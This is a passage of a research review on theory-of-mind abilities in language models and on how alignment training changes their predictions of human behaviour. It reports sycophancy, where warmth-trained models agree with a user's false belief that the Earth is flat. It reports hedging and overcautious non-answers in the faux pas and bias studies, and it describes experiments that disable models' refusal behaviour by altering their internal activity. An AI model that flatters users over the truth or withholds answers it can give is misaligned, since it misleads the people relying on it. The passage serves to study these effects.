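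Instructing the models to infer the user's background before answering largely closed the gap for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen3-VL 32B and Gemma 4 31B, but a clear gap remained for the smaller Qwen and Gemma models. Miao and colleagues searched the models' written reasoning for an explicit step from the user's country to the unit and found it in 93% of cases for Gemma 4 31B, 37% for a Gemma 4 model of about 4 billion parameters and 3% for the smallest. The search relied on simple word patterns and probably missed some valid reasoning, but the results suggest that the small models often identified the country and then did not use it.

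People make such mistakes too. Annotators who had lived in a country for at least five years played the chatbot and used the right unit for users from that country 91.2% of the time. When the user was American, annotators from the other nine countries did so 75.0% of the time. Both figures exclude annotators who got most of their answers wrong.

CAPRI tests whether a model uses what it has inferred about a person, but it does so with units of measurement, which are conventions rather than mental states. Antoine's country settles the answer, so a model only has to associate France with Celsius, without working out what Antoine believes, wants or feels. CAPRI includes no one who prefers a different unit from the one used in their country. The case of the dumpling guest is harder, because the guest's background doesn't settle whether a refusal is genuine. A perfect score on CAPRI would therefore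 be weak evidence of cultural mental-state modelling. A poor score would be more worrying, since a model that can't use a person's country to choose a unit seems unlikely to use it to infer what the person wants.

A smaller part of CAPRI comes a little closer to how people think, with questions about whether a clock shows "afternoon" or "evening" and whether a basket holds "few" or "some" eggs. These questions have no correct answers, so Miao and colleagues measured only how much the answers varied between countries. On ten clock pictures, a single cue changed Gemini's answer in the same way for nine of the ten countries, from "evening" to "night". Benchmarks of how emotions differ between cultures are better suited to the question about minds.

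### Predicting a partner and responding to one

SimpleToM and CAPRI tested only aligned models. *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) also tested base models. It distinguishes literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. These terms don't fully match SimpleToM's, which classes predicting that Mary will pay as applied theory of mind. Under Riemer and colleagues' definitions that prediction is literal, and a functional test would check whether the model warns her.

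They had models play 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent who always makes the same move. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They measured functional theory of mind by regret, which is the difference between what the best possible player would have earned and what the model earned:

regret per round = (1/T) × Σ (r* − r)

T is the number of rounds, r the model's reward in a round and r* the best player's. Against an opponent who always plays Rock, a model that always plays Paper has a regret of 0, and one that moves at random has a regret of about 1. The researchers also asked each model to predict the opponent's moves. These are the results for Llama 2, with 95% intervals for regret:

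| Llama 2 model | Correct predictions (%) | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 95.6 | 0.972 ± 0.039 |
| 7B chat | 94.3 | 0.904 ± 0.151 |
| 13B base | 96.7 | 1.015 ± 0.044 |
| 13B chat | 93.7 | 0.891 ± 0.173 |
| 70B base | 96.8 | 0.971 ± 0.067 |
| 70B chat | 92.1 | 0.857 ± 0.142 |

At every size, the chat model predicted its opponent less accurately than the base model but responded to it better. If alignment training improved only the surface of social reasoning, it should improve what a model can report about people more than how it acts on that information. Instead, the predictions got worse and the behaviour, if anything, improved, so a single scale from surface to depth cannot describe the change.

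The improvement in behaviour is uncertain, though. The intervals for regret overlap at all three sizes, and if tuning had no effect, the chat model would have lower regret in all three pairs about one time in eight. All six models played very poorly. Llama 2 70B chat earned about 0.14 points per round in a game where it could have earned nearly 1, while a simple program that learned from the results had a regret of only 0.083.

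The loss in prediction is statistically clearer but may have little to do with understanding other players. A base model that has seen "Rock" forty times in a row will predict another "Rock", as it would with any repeated word. Riemer and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning moves a model away from predicting the next item and towards making decisions. That would explain both changes even if the model's understanding of other players stayed the same.

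A 32-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs played almost perfectly against the same opponents, with a regret of 0.074, but correctly predicted only 63.7% of their moves. If it had chosen the best replies to its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.544. It played poorly against opponents that adapted to its moves in this game, with a regret of 0.906.

Even a model that knows what its partner will do doesn't always respond well. When Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3 70B Instruct its opponent's actual next move, its regret was still 0.238. Since it already knew the move, its remaining difficulty was working out the winning reply from a long record of moves and payoffs.

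More recent models show a gap between answering questions about beliefs and completing harder tasks that depend on them. *EnactToM* (2026) had seven frontier models control agents that had to decide whom to inform and when. On the hard tasks, the models answered 45% of questions about beliefs correctly on average, but none completed any task on all three attempts. Gemini Pro, among the best at the questions, scored 63.3% on them and completed 6.7% of the tasks in single runs. Such tasks also require planning and communication, so a model could fail them even if it used everything it had inferred about its partners' beliefs.

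### Unlinked knowledge or a taught default

These results may mean that models have the relevant knowledge but do not connect it to the task. Miao and colleagues interpret CAPRI this way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models may draw on such knowledge only when the context looks like a theory-of-mind problem. If so, a reminder about Mary's awareness would work by making the story look like one.

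Other research on culture supports this reading. Asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o said orange, but it said green when asked about pumpkins in Japan. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) compared questions in a local language with English questions that began with a phrase such as "I live in Turkey". Stating the country raised accuracy by 37 points for the tuned Llama 3.1 8B and by 20 for the 70B version. Even a single local word, such as the name of a dish, greatly reduced this gap. Adding a signal to a model's internal state could also shift its answers towards the local culture without any mention of the country, which would be hard to explain if the model lacked the knowledge.

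Another explanation is that post-training teaches a default answer that overrides what the model has inferred. In SimpleToM, the wrong option is often the responsible thing to do, such as reporting mouldy chips, and a model trained to be careful might favour it. This would explain why large models scored far below chance, which a missing link between inference and answer does not explain on its own. But the story also states that the chips are mouldy, and a model that simply responded to that fact would make the same mistake even without alignment training. Repeating SimpleToM on models without their safety tuning can help to separate these explanations.

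CAPRI's defaults fit the idea of an override poorly. Without any cues, Qwen3-VL 32B guessed that the user was American 94% of the time, yet the models mostly answered in metric units. A model that acted on its guess would have used Fahrenheit and miles. Prices were the exception, and Gemini gave them in dollars every time. Miao and colleagues found that "USD" appears about twice as often in a large collection of web text as all the other currencies in the test combined, so pretraining could explain that default.

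The best evidence that instruction tuning teaches models to default to American answers comes from Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*. They asked questions in 12 languages without naming a country, even though the answers, such as the emergency phone number, depend on the country. Open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters gave the American answer to non-English questions more often after instruction tuning than before. The prompts for both versions included the same three worked examples of the format, so the base models' trouble with answering questions is unlikely to explain the difference.

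But Mor-Lan and colleagues counted an American answer wherever it appeared in a response. Asked in Korean for an international dialling code, one model listed the Korean, American and Japanese codes. The response counted towards American bias even though it included the Korean code. Tuned models listed more answers than their base versions, and this increase correlated at 0.95 with the rise in American answers. Across the study's 32 models, 17.5% of responses added an American answer to a correct local one, while 6.5% replaced the local answer with an American one. Instruction tuning thus seems to have taught models to list alternatives, including American ones, more than to discard what they knew about the user's country.

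The two readings are compatible, since a default matters most when a model does not connect its knowledge to the question, but they predict different things about base models. If post-training creates the override, a base model should have a smaller gap between knowing and using than its aligned version. The base model should already have the gap if the knowledge was never linked to the question. Results on Kouwenhoven's false-belief stories give limited support to the second prediction. Before any tuning, OLMo 2 7B did far worse on false beliefs with "goes to get" than with "thinks", and instruction tuning narrowed that difference across the models in the study.

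Beyond those stories, the evidence from matched pairs consists mainly of Riemer's three Llama 2 pairs and Mor-Lan's questions about countries. Veselovsky and colleagues included the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but analysed their gap by model size rather than by training. SimpleToM, CAPRI and the experiments by Saxena and colleagues included no base models. Running SimpleToM and CAPRI on the Olmo checkpoints would take fairly little compute. SimpleToM could be scored by comparing the probabilities of "pay" and "report", and a version of CAPRI without pictures by comparing those of "°C" and "°F". If a base model chose Celsius for Antoine more often than its aligned version did, though both identified him as French, that would give the override reading support it now lacks.

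## Whether aligned models predict what people do or what people approve of

If post-training teaches a default that overrides what a model has inferred, the default should cause the most errors where people behave in ways that raters dislike. Suppose a woman has had her neighbours to dinner three times and they have never invited her back. Friends might advise her to be patient or to raise it kindly, but many hosts would stop inviting them. A descriptive model of people, which captures what they do, would predict that she won't invite them a fourth time. A normative model would wrongly predict that she stays patient, because it captures what people think others should do.

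Pretraining text includes people who sulk, bluff and get even, as well as advice against doing so, and a model has to predict both. In preference training, raters judge the advice in a reply about the neighbours but never learn what the host did, so the training doesn't correct a model that starts to predict that everyone will be patient. A model could avoid this shift by learning to recommend patience while still predicting that the invitations will stop, as a good counsellor might.

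### Ten thousand decisions

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 aligned models with base models from the same developers. The pairs came from 23 families and had up to 72 billion parameters. Each model had to predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of game:

- In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value every round, and the person accepts or rejects each offer.
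- In persuasion, a seller describes a product in each of 20 rounds, and the person decides whether to buy. The seller profits from every sale, so has a reason to lie.
- In negotiation, a buyer and a seller propose prices for one item. The person can accept, reject or leave to trade with somebody else.
- In repeated matrix games, two players each choose between two options for ten rounds, and a fixed table gives the payoffs. One was the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the other was the Battle of the Sexes, in which players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

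All these people played against language models or against moves computed in advance from one. In the matrix games they knew this was possible, while in the other three the opponent just had a name, such as Alice.

Each prompt gave the rules, the person's role and the game so far, and broke off where the next word would state the decision. The researchers took the probabilities of the possible decisions and rescaled them to add up to one. For bargaining, this gives:

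p(accept) = P("accept") / [ P("accept") + P("reject") ]

A model that assigns 0.54 to "accept", 0.36 to "reject" and 0.10 to other words predicts acceptance with probability 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.6. The researchers correlated these predictions with people's decisions, counting an acceptance as 1 and a refusal as 0. A positive correlation means that the model tended to give acceptance a higher probability where people did accept, and a negative one means the reverse. Within each pair, the model with the higher correlation won.

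They ran the same comparison on two sets of choices with no earlier rounds. One set contained 2,416 matrix games that people played only once, and the other contained 1,001 choices between lotteries. In one such choice, the first lottery had a 60% chance of paying $10 and otherwise paid $2, while the second had an 80% chance of paying $7 and otherwise paid $1. For both sets, they correlated the predictions with the share of people who chose each option.

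| Setting | Pairs won by the base model | Pairs won by the aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In the four games with several rounds, the base models won 213 comparisons and the aligned models won 22. The aligned models won by 4.1 to 1 on one-shot games, leading in all 12 types, and by 2.2 to 1 on lotteries.

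The 213–22 result depends partly on which pairs the researchers counted. They excluded a pair from a game if either model put less than 80% of its probability on the decision words, or if both models had correlations below 0.3. This left fewer than half of the 480 possible comparisons. Without these filters, the base models won 380–100, which is less lopsided but still a clear lead. Persuasion was the most sensitive to the filters, since removing only the correlation rule changed the count from 32–4 to 35–17.

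Three of the 120 pairs also do not match a model with the base model it was trained from. Each of the three CodeLlama instruct models is paired with two different base models, and it cannot have been trained from both. These three pairs are too few to produce a lead of this size.

A base model could win a comparison without predicting people well. In bargaining, persuasion and negotiation, no base or aligned model reached a correlation of 0.5. The gap between the base and aligned versions of a model could still be large. In bargaining, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.45 and the aligned version −0.03. For the 70B models, the correlations were 0.39 and −0.27, so the aligned version tended to predict acceptance where people refused.

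### Different prompts, same winners

The aligned models received the games in their chat format and the base models received them as plain text, which might have favoured the base models. The base models' lead fell to 5.0:1 when both received plain text, and was 5.3:1 when both received the chat format, which the base models had not been trained on. The format may therefore explain part of the original lead, but not most of it.

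Base models still predicted decisions in bargaining and negotiation better than aligned models when Shapira and colleagues explicitly asked for a prediction of what a participant had decided. They tested this prompt because the aligned models might have been saying what they would do themselves, or what a player should do, without a clear request for a prediction. The base models won 105 comparisons to 3 with the explicit request, compared with 101 to 5 under the standard prompt. They also won 100 to 6 when the models were told to play a selfish person, and 102 to 4 when told to play an emotional one.

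These counts show only which model was ahead, so the instruction could have improved the aligned models' predictions without changing the winner. But it did not close the gap. In SimpleToM, by contrast, a reminder of what Mary knew corrected most of the models' predictions. That reminder supplied a specific fact, whereas "predict what a participant decided" doesn't tell the model how people react to a low offer.

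The prompts had to follow a fixed structure because, with looser endings such as "Answer:", the base models put too little probability on the decision words for a fair test. The result therefore applies only to predictions read from word probabilities in a structured prompt. A base model may be much less useful to someone who asks it a question in ordinary language.

### What changes after the first round

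In the opening round, the aligned models led by 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion. Chance could easily explain the last two leads. From the second round on, the base models led by 82 to 4 in bargaining, 56 to 1 in negotiation and 31 to 8 in persuasion. The rules of each game stayed the same, so the reversal is probably related to how the players had already treated each other.

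Shapira and colleagues attribute this to a normative bias. In a first encounter, people do roughly what a norm recommends, so a model that predicts they will follow the norm is fairly accurate. Later, people punish low offers, stop trusting a seller who lied and return favours. The aligned models still predict that people will follow the norm, so their predictions are less accurate.

A Prisoner's Dilemma with invented payoffs shows how this could happen. Each player gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $5 and the other gets nothing. Ana and her partner cooperate for three rounds, then her partner defects in the fourth and takes the $5. Many people in Ana's place would defect in the fifth round to get even, but a rater would probably prefer a reply in which she cooperates again.

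Suppose that 80% of people cooperate after their partner has cooperated, and 30% after their partner has defected. A base model predicts 70% and 40%, which is imprecise but has the right order. Shapira and colleagues describe the effect of preference training with a standard formula:

π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) × exp( r(x) / β )

Here π₀(x) is the probability of response x before training, r(x) is its reward, π*(x) is its probability after ideal training, and β has the same role as in DPO. If cooperating has a higher reward than defecting, ideal training multiplies the odds of cooperation by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in reward.

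Suppose training triples the model's predicted odds of cooperation in every situation. Its predictions rise from 70% to 88% after the partner cooperates, and from 40% to 67% after a betrayal. They are now too high, but the model still expects less cooperation after a betrayal, so the correlation with people's choices would change little. For the correlation to disappear, the reward has to depend on what the partner did before. If raters admire forgiveness more than ordinary cooperation, training might triple the odds after cooperation and multiply them by twelve after a betrayal. The predictions would then be 88% and 89%, almost the same whatever the partner did.

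A general preference for nice behaviour is therefore unlikely to explain correlations that fall to zero or below. Post-training must also have changed how the models' predictions depend on the history of the game. Ana's game shows how that could happen, but other games give better evidence that it did. Among the games for which Shapira and colleagues describe the gap in correlation by model size, the gap was smallest in the repeated matrix games, with a median of 0.04 for the smallest models and 0.11 for the largest. The medians were 0.22 and 0.36 in bargaining, and 0.35 and 0.43 in negotiation. Shapira and colleagues also combined the Prisoner's Dilemma with the Battle of the Sexes and did not report predictions after a betrayal separately.

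### Two kinds of norm

"Normative" can mean what people approve of, such as fairness and forgiveness, or what is rational under a theory of choice. The explanation for the repeated games uses the first meaning. For the one-shot games, Shapira and colleagues measured how close the models came to Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The aligned models' predictions correlated with equilibrium at 0.41 on average, compared with 0.28 for the base models' predictions and 0.62 for people's choices. A model that moved closer to equilibrium therefore also came closer to predicting what people chose.

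In a single round of Ana's game, the two kinds of norm conflict. Defecting earns her $5 instead of $3 if her partner cooperates, and $1 instead of nothing if her partner defects. Both players therefore defect in equilibrium, which few raters would call considerate. Yet aligned models won by 57 to 14 on one-shot games of this type, where they should have struggled if approval were the whole explanation.

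Shapira and colleagues suggest that such games are common in training text and that alignment may reinforce textbook answers. The aligned models may also be better at reading a table of payoffs or following instructions. In either case, the success on one-shot games and the failure on repeated ones may have different causes. The success does count against the simple explanation that post-training damaged the models' abilities in general, because then they should have done worse everywhere.

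Another possibility, as with Riemer's Llama 2 models, is that base models are simply better at continuing patterns. Someone who bought from the seller in the last five rounds will often buy again, and a base model might predict this without representing trust. That would also explain why the base models' advantage appears only after the first round.

Pattern continuation is a less convincing explanation in bargaining and negotiation, where an acceptance ends the game. A person's earlier decisions in the same game must all have been refusals, so copying them would always predict another refusal and would help little in predicting when the person accepts. In persuasion, the base models led by 14.5 to 1 when the seller knew the product's quality, and so could lie about it, but by only 2.3 to 1 when the seller did not. Copying the buyer's past decisions should help about equally in both cases.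 The base models therefore seem to use something about how the other player has behaved, although Shapira and colleagues leave open which aspect of repeated play matters.

### Judging people instead of predicting them

A study at the University of Southern California did not find that alignment changed models' social judgments in a consistent direction, which it should do if it pushes them towards one approved view of people. Tak (2025) summarises the work, which he did with three colleagues, in *How Language Models Form Social Impressions (and what that reveals)*. They used affect control theory, a sociological theory for calculating the impression an event makes from who acts, what they do and to whom. A professor praising a student, for example, makes a different impression from a stranger confronting a nurse.

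The researchers generated nearly 26,000 such events and compared models' impressions with the theory's predictions. Tak's page *Talks and presentations* lists several tuned versions of Llama 3, with GPT-4 as a baseline, and says the study focused on impressions of gender. Most models judged an event mainly by who the actor was and largely ignored the action and its recipient. Post-training had inconsistent effects, making some models more extreme and moving others further from the theory.

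This is evidence against a uniform shift towards approved judgments, but it does not contradict the results from the games. The study compared the models' answers with a theory's calculations rather than new ratings from people, and it measured impressions of someone, such as a professor, rather than predictions of what they would do next. Still, a model that judges a nurse the same way whether she comforts or insults a patient ignores what she did, much as an aligned model in the repeated games seems to make poor use of what an opponent did. Since Tak describes this rigidity as typical of most of the models, alignment is probably not its only cause.

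Raters may approve of either honesty or kindness, so the trade-off between them provides a test. Murthy and colleagues estimated how models balance the two when someone has to comment on a friend's bad cake. Their measure φ describes the balance a speaker wants to be seen to strike, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure informativeness. In an earlier study, people trying to be informative had a φ of 0.49, and people trying to be kind had a φ of 0.37. The open models that Murthy and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning ended at about 0.7, without any instruction to be frank. These preference-trained models therefore seem to have depicted speakers as blunter than people are, rather than kinder, although the scales and instructions differed between the two studies.

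The direction also depended on the training data. Models trained on UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset that rewards truthfulness and following instructions, gave more weight to being informative. Models trained on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences for helpful and harmless responses gave more weight to the listener's feelings. This fits the idea that models move towards whatever their raters reward, which may not be niceness. But none of the runs started from a base model.

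Murthy and colleagues also found that leading models of early 2025, when told to pursue a particular goal, exaggerated it more than people do. When told to make someone feel good, the models gave a lot of weight to how they came across and little to informing the listener or improving the listener's feelings. Murthy and colleagues had predicted that a sycophantic model, one that tends to please users at the expense of the truth, would show this pattern. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) found that models can report such positive impressions of users that their reports are unreliable, so it used probes of the models' internal states instead.

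### Training for warmth

Rewarding a model for a pleasant manner may also change what it asserts, and this is easier to test with facts than with people's motives. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer without changing their content. They then fine-tuned five aligned models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and asked them questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

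Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points is higher than this average and seems to describe the harder conditions. When the user's message included a false belief, the increase was 11 points. In one example, a user who was feeling down said they thought the Earth was flat. The original model gently corrected them, but the warm one said it was sorry they felt that way and agreed.

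The training did not simply make the models less capable. Their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except that Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.6 points on one test. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and these performed about as well as the original models or better. Fine-tuning alone was therefore evidently not the problem, though the warm and cold replies may have differed in ways other than warmth.

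Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warm language in human writing tends to go with avoiding contradiction, so training a model towards one may also teach it the other. The normative explanation of the games requires a similar effect, in which training a model on how a good reply sounds also changes what it treats as true or likely. The warmth-training results make this effect more plausible but do not show that it happened in the games. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning on models that developers had already aligned, and they tested the models on facts, not on predictions of behaviour.

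The errors were also most common when users expressed sadness, where the gap between the warm and original models reached 11.9 points. The warm models must have detected this openly stated feeling to react to it in this way, but it affected answers that should not have depended on it.

### From choices to beliefs and cultures

A model can predict that someone will reject a low offer without inferring that the person feels insulted, because people usually reject low offers. The game results therefore do not show that base models understand other players better. They also do not contradict the false-belief results, in which instruction tuning improved predictions of where Sean would look for his book. Nobody approves or disapproves of looking in the box, so a bias toward predicting approved behavior would not affect that prediction. Post-training could make a model better at inferring what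 Sean knows and worse at predicting what he will do to Anna once he finds out that she moved his book.

The result is also limited to 120 pairs of open-weight models. The base models' lead grew with size among these, but that does not show that the lead persists in the strongest models of late 2026. Those models have more capacity to separate advice from prediction, and their developers use different training methods.

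Shapira and colleagues did not compare cultures. A normative default could matter more where people's behaviour departs further from the raters' norms, but none of these studies tests this. For example, a model whose raters admired hosts who accept a first refusal would be wrong about hosts in places where courtesy requires a third offer.

One possible test is to have people from several countries play the same bargaining game, and to ask raters like those developers employ which replies they approve of. If aligned models predict what raters approve of rather than what people do, base models should outpredict them most in the countries where people's play differs most from what the raters approve of. But the base models' lead might be the same everywhere, because a base model also has defaults, which come from the text it was trained on, and it may be just as wrong about people in Chengdu.

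## What safety tuning changes in reasoning about minds

When an aligned model predicts that a host will go on inviting neighbours who never invite her back, it may have inferred wrongly how she will act, or inferred correctly but given a more acceptable answer. On the third view of alignment, the second explanation is more likely, because safety tuning changes a model's answers about minds but not its inferences. If that is right, questions that make it easier to commit to an answer should elicit inferences that are otherwise missing from the model's answers. Undoing safety tuning should also change what the model says about minds without changing its scores on theory-of-mind tests.

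### Did Lisa know about the curtains?

Early evidence for this view came from *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024), which gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the chat version of Llama 2 70B five kinds of test. GPT-4 matched or beat people on false beliefs, irony, hints and Strange Stories, but it did worse on faux pas, where a speaker says something hurtful without realising it. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible and hopes that Jill will replace them. People usually conclude that Lisa didn't know the curtains were new. GPT-4 recognised that such a remark would hurt, but when asked whether the speaker knew, it often answered that this was unclear from the story. Only two of 349 responses said that the speaker did know.

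Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. GPT-4 might have been unable to infer what Lisa knew, it might have thought of several possibilities without being able to rank them, or it might have ranked them correctly but declined to commit, which they called hyperconservatism. To test these explanations, they asked GPT-4 whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or that she didn't. GPT-4 should still have failed if it could not make the inference, and should have called the possibilities equally likely if it could not rank them, but it got every story right.

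But every one of those stories contained a faux pas, so "didn't know" was always correct, just as "no" is always correct for SimpleToM's awareness questions. The researchers then wrote six new stories, each in three versions: one where the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know, one where it suggested that the speaker did, and one where it gave no hint. GPT-4's answers changed between versions in the same direction as people's. Llama 2, which had outscored people on the original test, gave similar answers whether the remark implied knowledge or gave no hint, so its high score probably came from a tendency to answer that the speaker didn't know.

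GPT-4's answers were still more cautious than people's. When the story contained no hint, 42 of its 90 responses were that it could not tell, compared with 28 of 303 responses from people. That answer was reasonable because the story didn't settle the matter. "Unclear" may also be the best answer to whether a guest wants dumplings after refusing them twice, if courtesy requires those refusals. Caution is a fault only when the evidence clearly favours one answer, as it does in Lisa's case.

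These experiments are good evidence that GPT-4 did not give an inference it could make, but they do not show that safety tuning was the reason. Strachan and colleagues suggest that the caution came from training meant to stop GPT models from making things up, but they had no base model for comparison. Llama 2's chat version was also safety-tuned, yet in the experiment with three versions it never answered that it could not tell. Al Nazi and colleagues attribute the opposite error to training for helpfulness and safety. In that error, models guess a pleasant answer when people say they cannot tell. Different training recipes might produce different errors, but it is hard to accept either explanation without testing models before and after training.

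Stronger evidence about the cause comes from questions with a fixed answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that accuracy on true-or-false questions dropped sharply when "Unknown" was available as a third option. The drop emerged through instruction tuning, and the models' middle layers still carried the correct answers, which later layers overrode. This pattern would support the third view, but replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated random word had a similar effect, so the extra option itself, rather than caution, may have caused the drop.

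### Whether newer models still hedge

Strachan and colleagues collected GPT-4's original faux pas answers in April 2023. That November, Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues tested it again on the adult version of the faux pas test, with prompts designed to discourage rambling (*Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, 2026). GPT-4 came close to human accuracy, but it used hedging words such as "maybe" in up to 42% of its responses. The raters scored hedging separately from accuracy, so a hedged answer could still count as correct.

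Newer models seem readier to commit, although the evidence comes from tests other than faux pas. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models rated how likely a character was to look in each of several containers. GPT-5 assigned about 100% to the container that fitted the character's false belief, while the older GPT-4o assigned it only 43% in one condition. GPT-5's rating shows no reluctance to commit, though it may be overconfident, since a real person might look elsewhere. GPT-5 also made no errors on the false-belief stories and Strange Stories in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*.

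Outright refusals show a similar contrast. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reports how often models failed to give a usable answer to questions designed to reveal bias. When asked directly, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and several other large models failed at most 0.4% of the time. Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model from 2024, failed on 99.2% of one set of yes-or-no questions. When the cues took the form of puzzles, it failed at most 3.4% of the time, so it was evidently able to answer. Gemma 2 9B is also one of the three models in the most direct study of safety tuning and theory of mind, so that study's results may not apply to newer models.

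### Three models without their refusals

Developers often want a chatbot not to claim that it is conscious. In people, though, attributing mental states to oneself is part of theory of mind, so suppressing such claims might also damage a model's reasoning about others. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* by comparing Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B with versions whose learned refusal behaviour they had disabled by altering the models' internal activity.

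They used three theory-of-mind tests. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* introduced the first, MoToMQA, which has true-or-false questions about characters in short stories, including what one character thinks another thinks. HiToM covers similarly nested beliefs, and they used the SimpleToM questions about awareness and behaviour. They also included MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The table shows how accuracy changed when they disabled refusal. The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if disabling refusal had no effect, and the intervals are calculated from the study's standard errors.

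| Test | Questions | Change in points | p | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoToMQA | 70 | +2.4 | .485 | −5 to +10 |
| HiToM | 200 | −4.2 | .063 | −9 to +1 |
| SimpleToM | 400 | +0.8 | .752 | −2 to +4 |
| MMLU | 300 | +2.1 | .162 | −1 to +5 |

None of these changes is statistically significant. The closest is a drop in HiToM accuracy when refusal was disabled (p = .063). If the drop is real, it suggests that safety tuning had helped slightly or that the intervention did some damage, not that safety tuning had impaired the models. But it is probably noise. The p-value rises to .567 after correction for the number of comparisons, and when the models answered without writing out their reasoning, disabling refusal was followed by a 2-point rise in HiToM accuracy.

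The intervals are wide, though, so the lack of a significant change doesn't show that safety tuning had no effect. Tuning could have lowered MoToMQA accuracy by 5 points, or raised it by 4, and this study probably couldn't have detected either change.

The original SimpleToM experiments left open whether models expect Mary to report the mouldy chips because safety tuning taught them to favour the responsible option. If so, disabling refusal should have improved their predictions, but accuracy hardly changed. This is evidence against the explanation, at least for these three models, but does not rule it out. Kim and colleagues combined the scores for awareness and behaviour, so a loss on one could have cancelled out a gain on the other. They also left out the question about whether the behaviour was reasonable, on which large models had done worst.

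Refusal is only part of safety tuning. A model may also have learned to prefer cautious advice, soften its judgments or deny having feelings, and some of these habits could survive after refusal is removed. A model trained without safety tuning from the start might therefore behave differently from the altered models that Kim and colleagues use to simulate one. Post-training as a whole may also do more harm than refusal alone. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Aoshima and Akiyama, 2025) found that post-training improved reading comprehension in open models from Meta, Microsoft and Mistral but tended to lower accuracy on harder theory-of-mind tasks.

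A July 2026 follow-up by the same team, *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026), tested the same three models and again found no significant effect of disabling refusal. MoToMQA fell by 1.4 points (p = .539) and HiToM rose by 0.2 (p = .866). The HiToM estimate was much more precise than before, with an interval of about −2 to +2.

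A second intervention, which pushed the models towards claiming to be conscious, lowered HiToM accuracy by 6.8 points from a baseline of 40.5% (p < .001). The abstract nevertheless says that the shifts in belief did not harm theory of mind. MMLU also fell by 2.1 points (p = .078), so the intervention may have disrupted the models' reasoning generally.

The follow-up also mentions that every model the team first examined did worse on theory of mind when its claims of self-consciousness were suppressed, and that this changed with each new release. The researchers give no figures, but they call the current independence of theory of mind from such claims an engineering accomplishment. If they are right, whether safety tuning harms theory of mind depends on how developers do the tuning.

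### Robots, cheetahs and the sea

The models' statements about minds changed much more. Mind attribution means saying that an entity, such as an animal, a robot or the model itself, has thoughts or feelings. In the March study, Kim and colleagues measured it with questions such as "To what extent does a cheetah experience emotions?", on a scale from 0 to 10. Without refusal, average ratings rose by 2.3 points for chatbots, 2.1 for technology, 2.3 for natural things such as the ocean and 1.6 for animals. The models also rated their own consciousness 2.1 points higher, and their stated belief in God rose by 2.9 points on a ten-point scale. All these changes had p-values below .001. Ratings of humans rose by only 0.7 (p = .050).

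Kim and colleagues conclude that safety tuning makes models attribute too little mind to animals, compared with people. The follow-up gives ratings for each model, and these complicate the conclusion. Each cell shows the rating with refusal and then without it, and the last column shows the average for 500 US residents:

| | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
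| Animals | 6.23 → 6.63 | 3.02 → 5.99 | 2.92 → 4.12 | 6.25 |
| Chatbots | 5.65 → 6.41 | 0.75 → 4.54 | 0.83 → 2.16 | 2.57 |
| Natural things | 5.73 → 6.52 | 0.76 → 4.66 | 0.41 → 1.61 | 2.36 |
| Technology | 4.84 → 5.78 | 0.82 → 3.81 | 0.01 → 1.25 | 1.86 |

With refusal intact, Llama already matched the American average for animals, so only the two Gemma models rated animals too low. Llama also rated chatbots more than twice as high as Americans did. Disabling refusal brought Gemma 2 9B closer to Americans in all four categories, but it moved Llama further away in all four and Gemma 2 2B in three. Disabling refusal therefore reliably raised mind attribution without consistently bringing it closer to human ratings.

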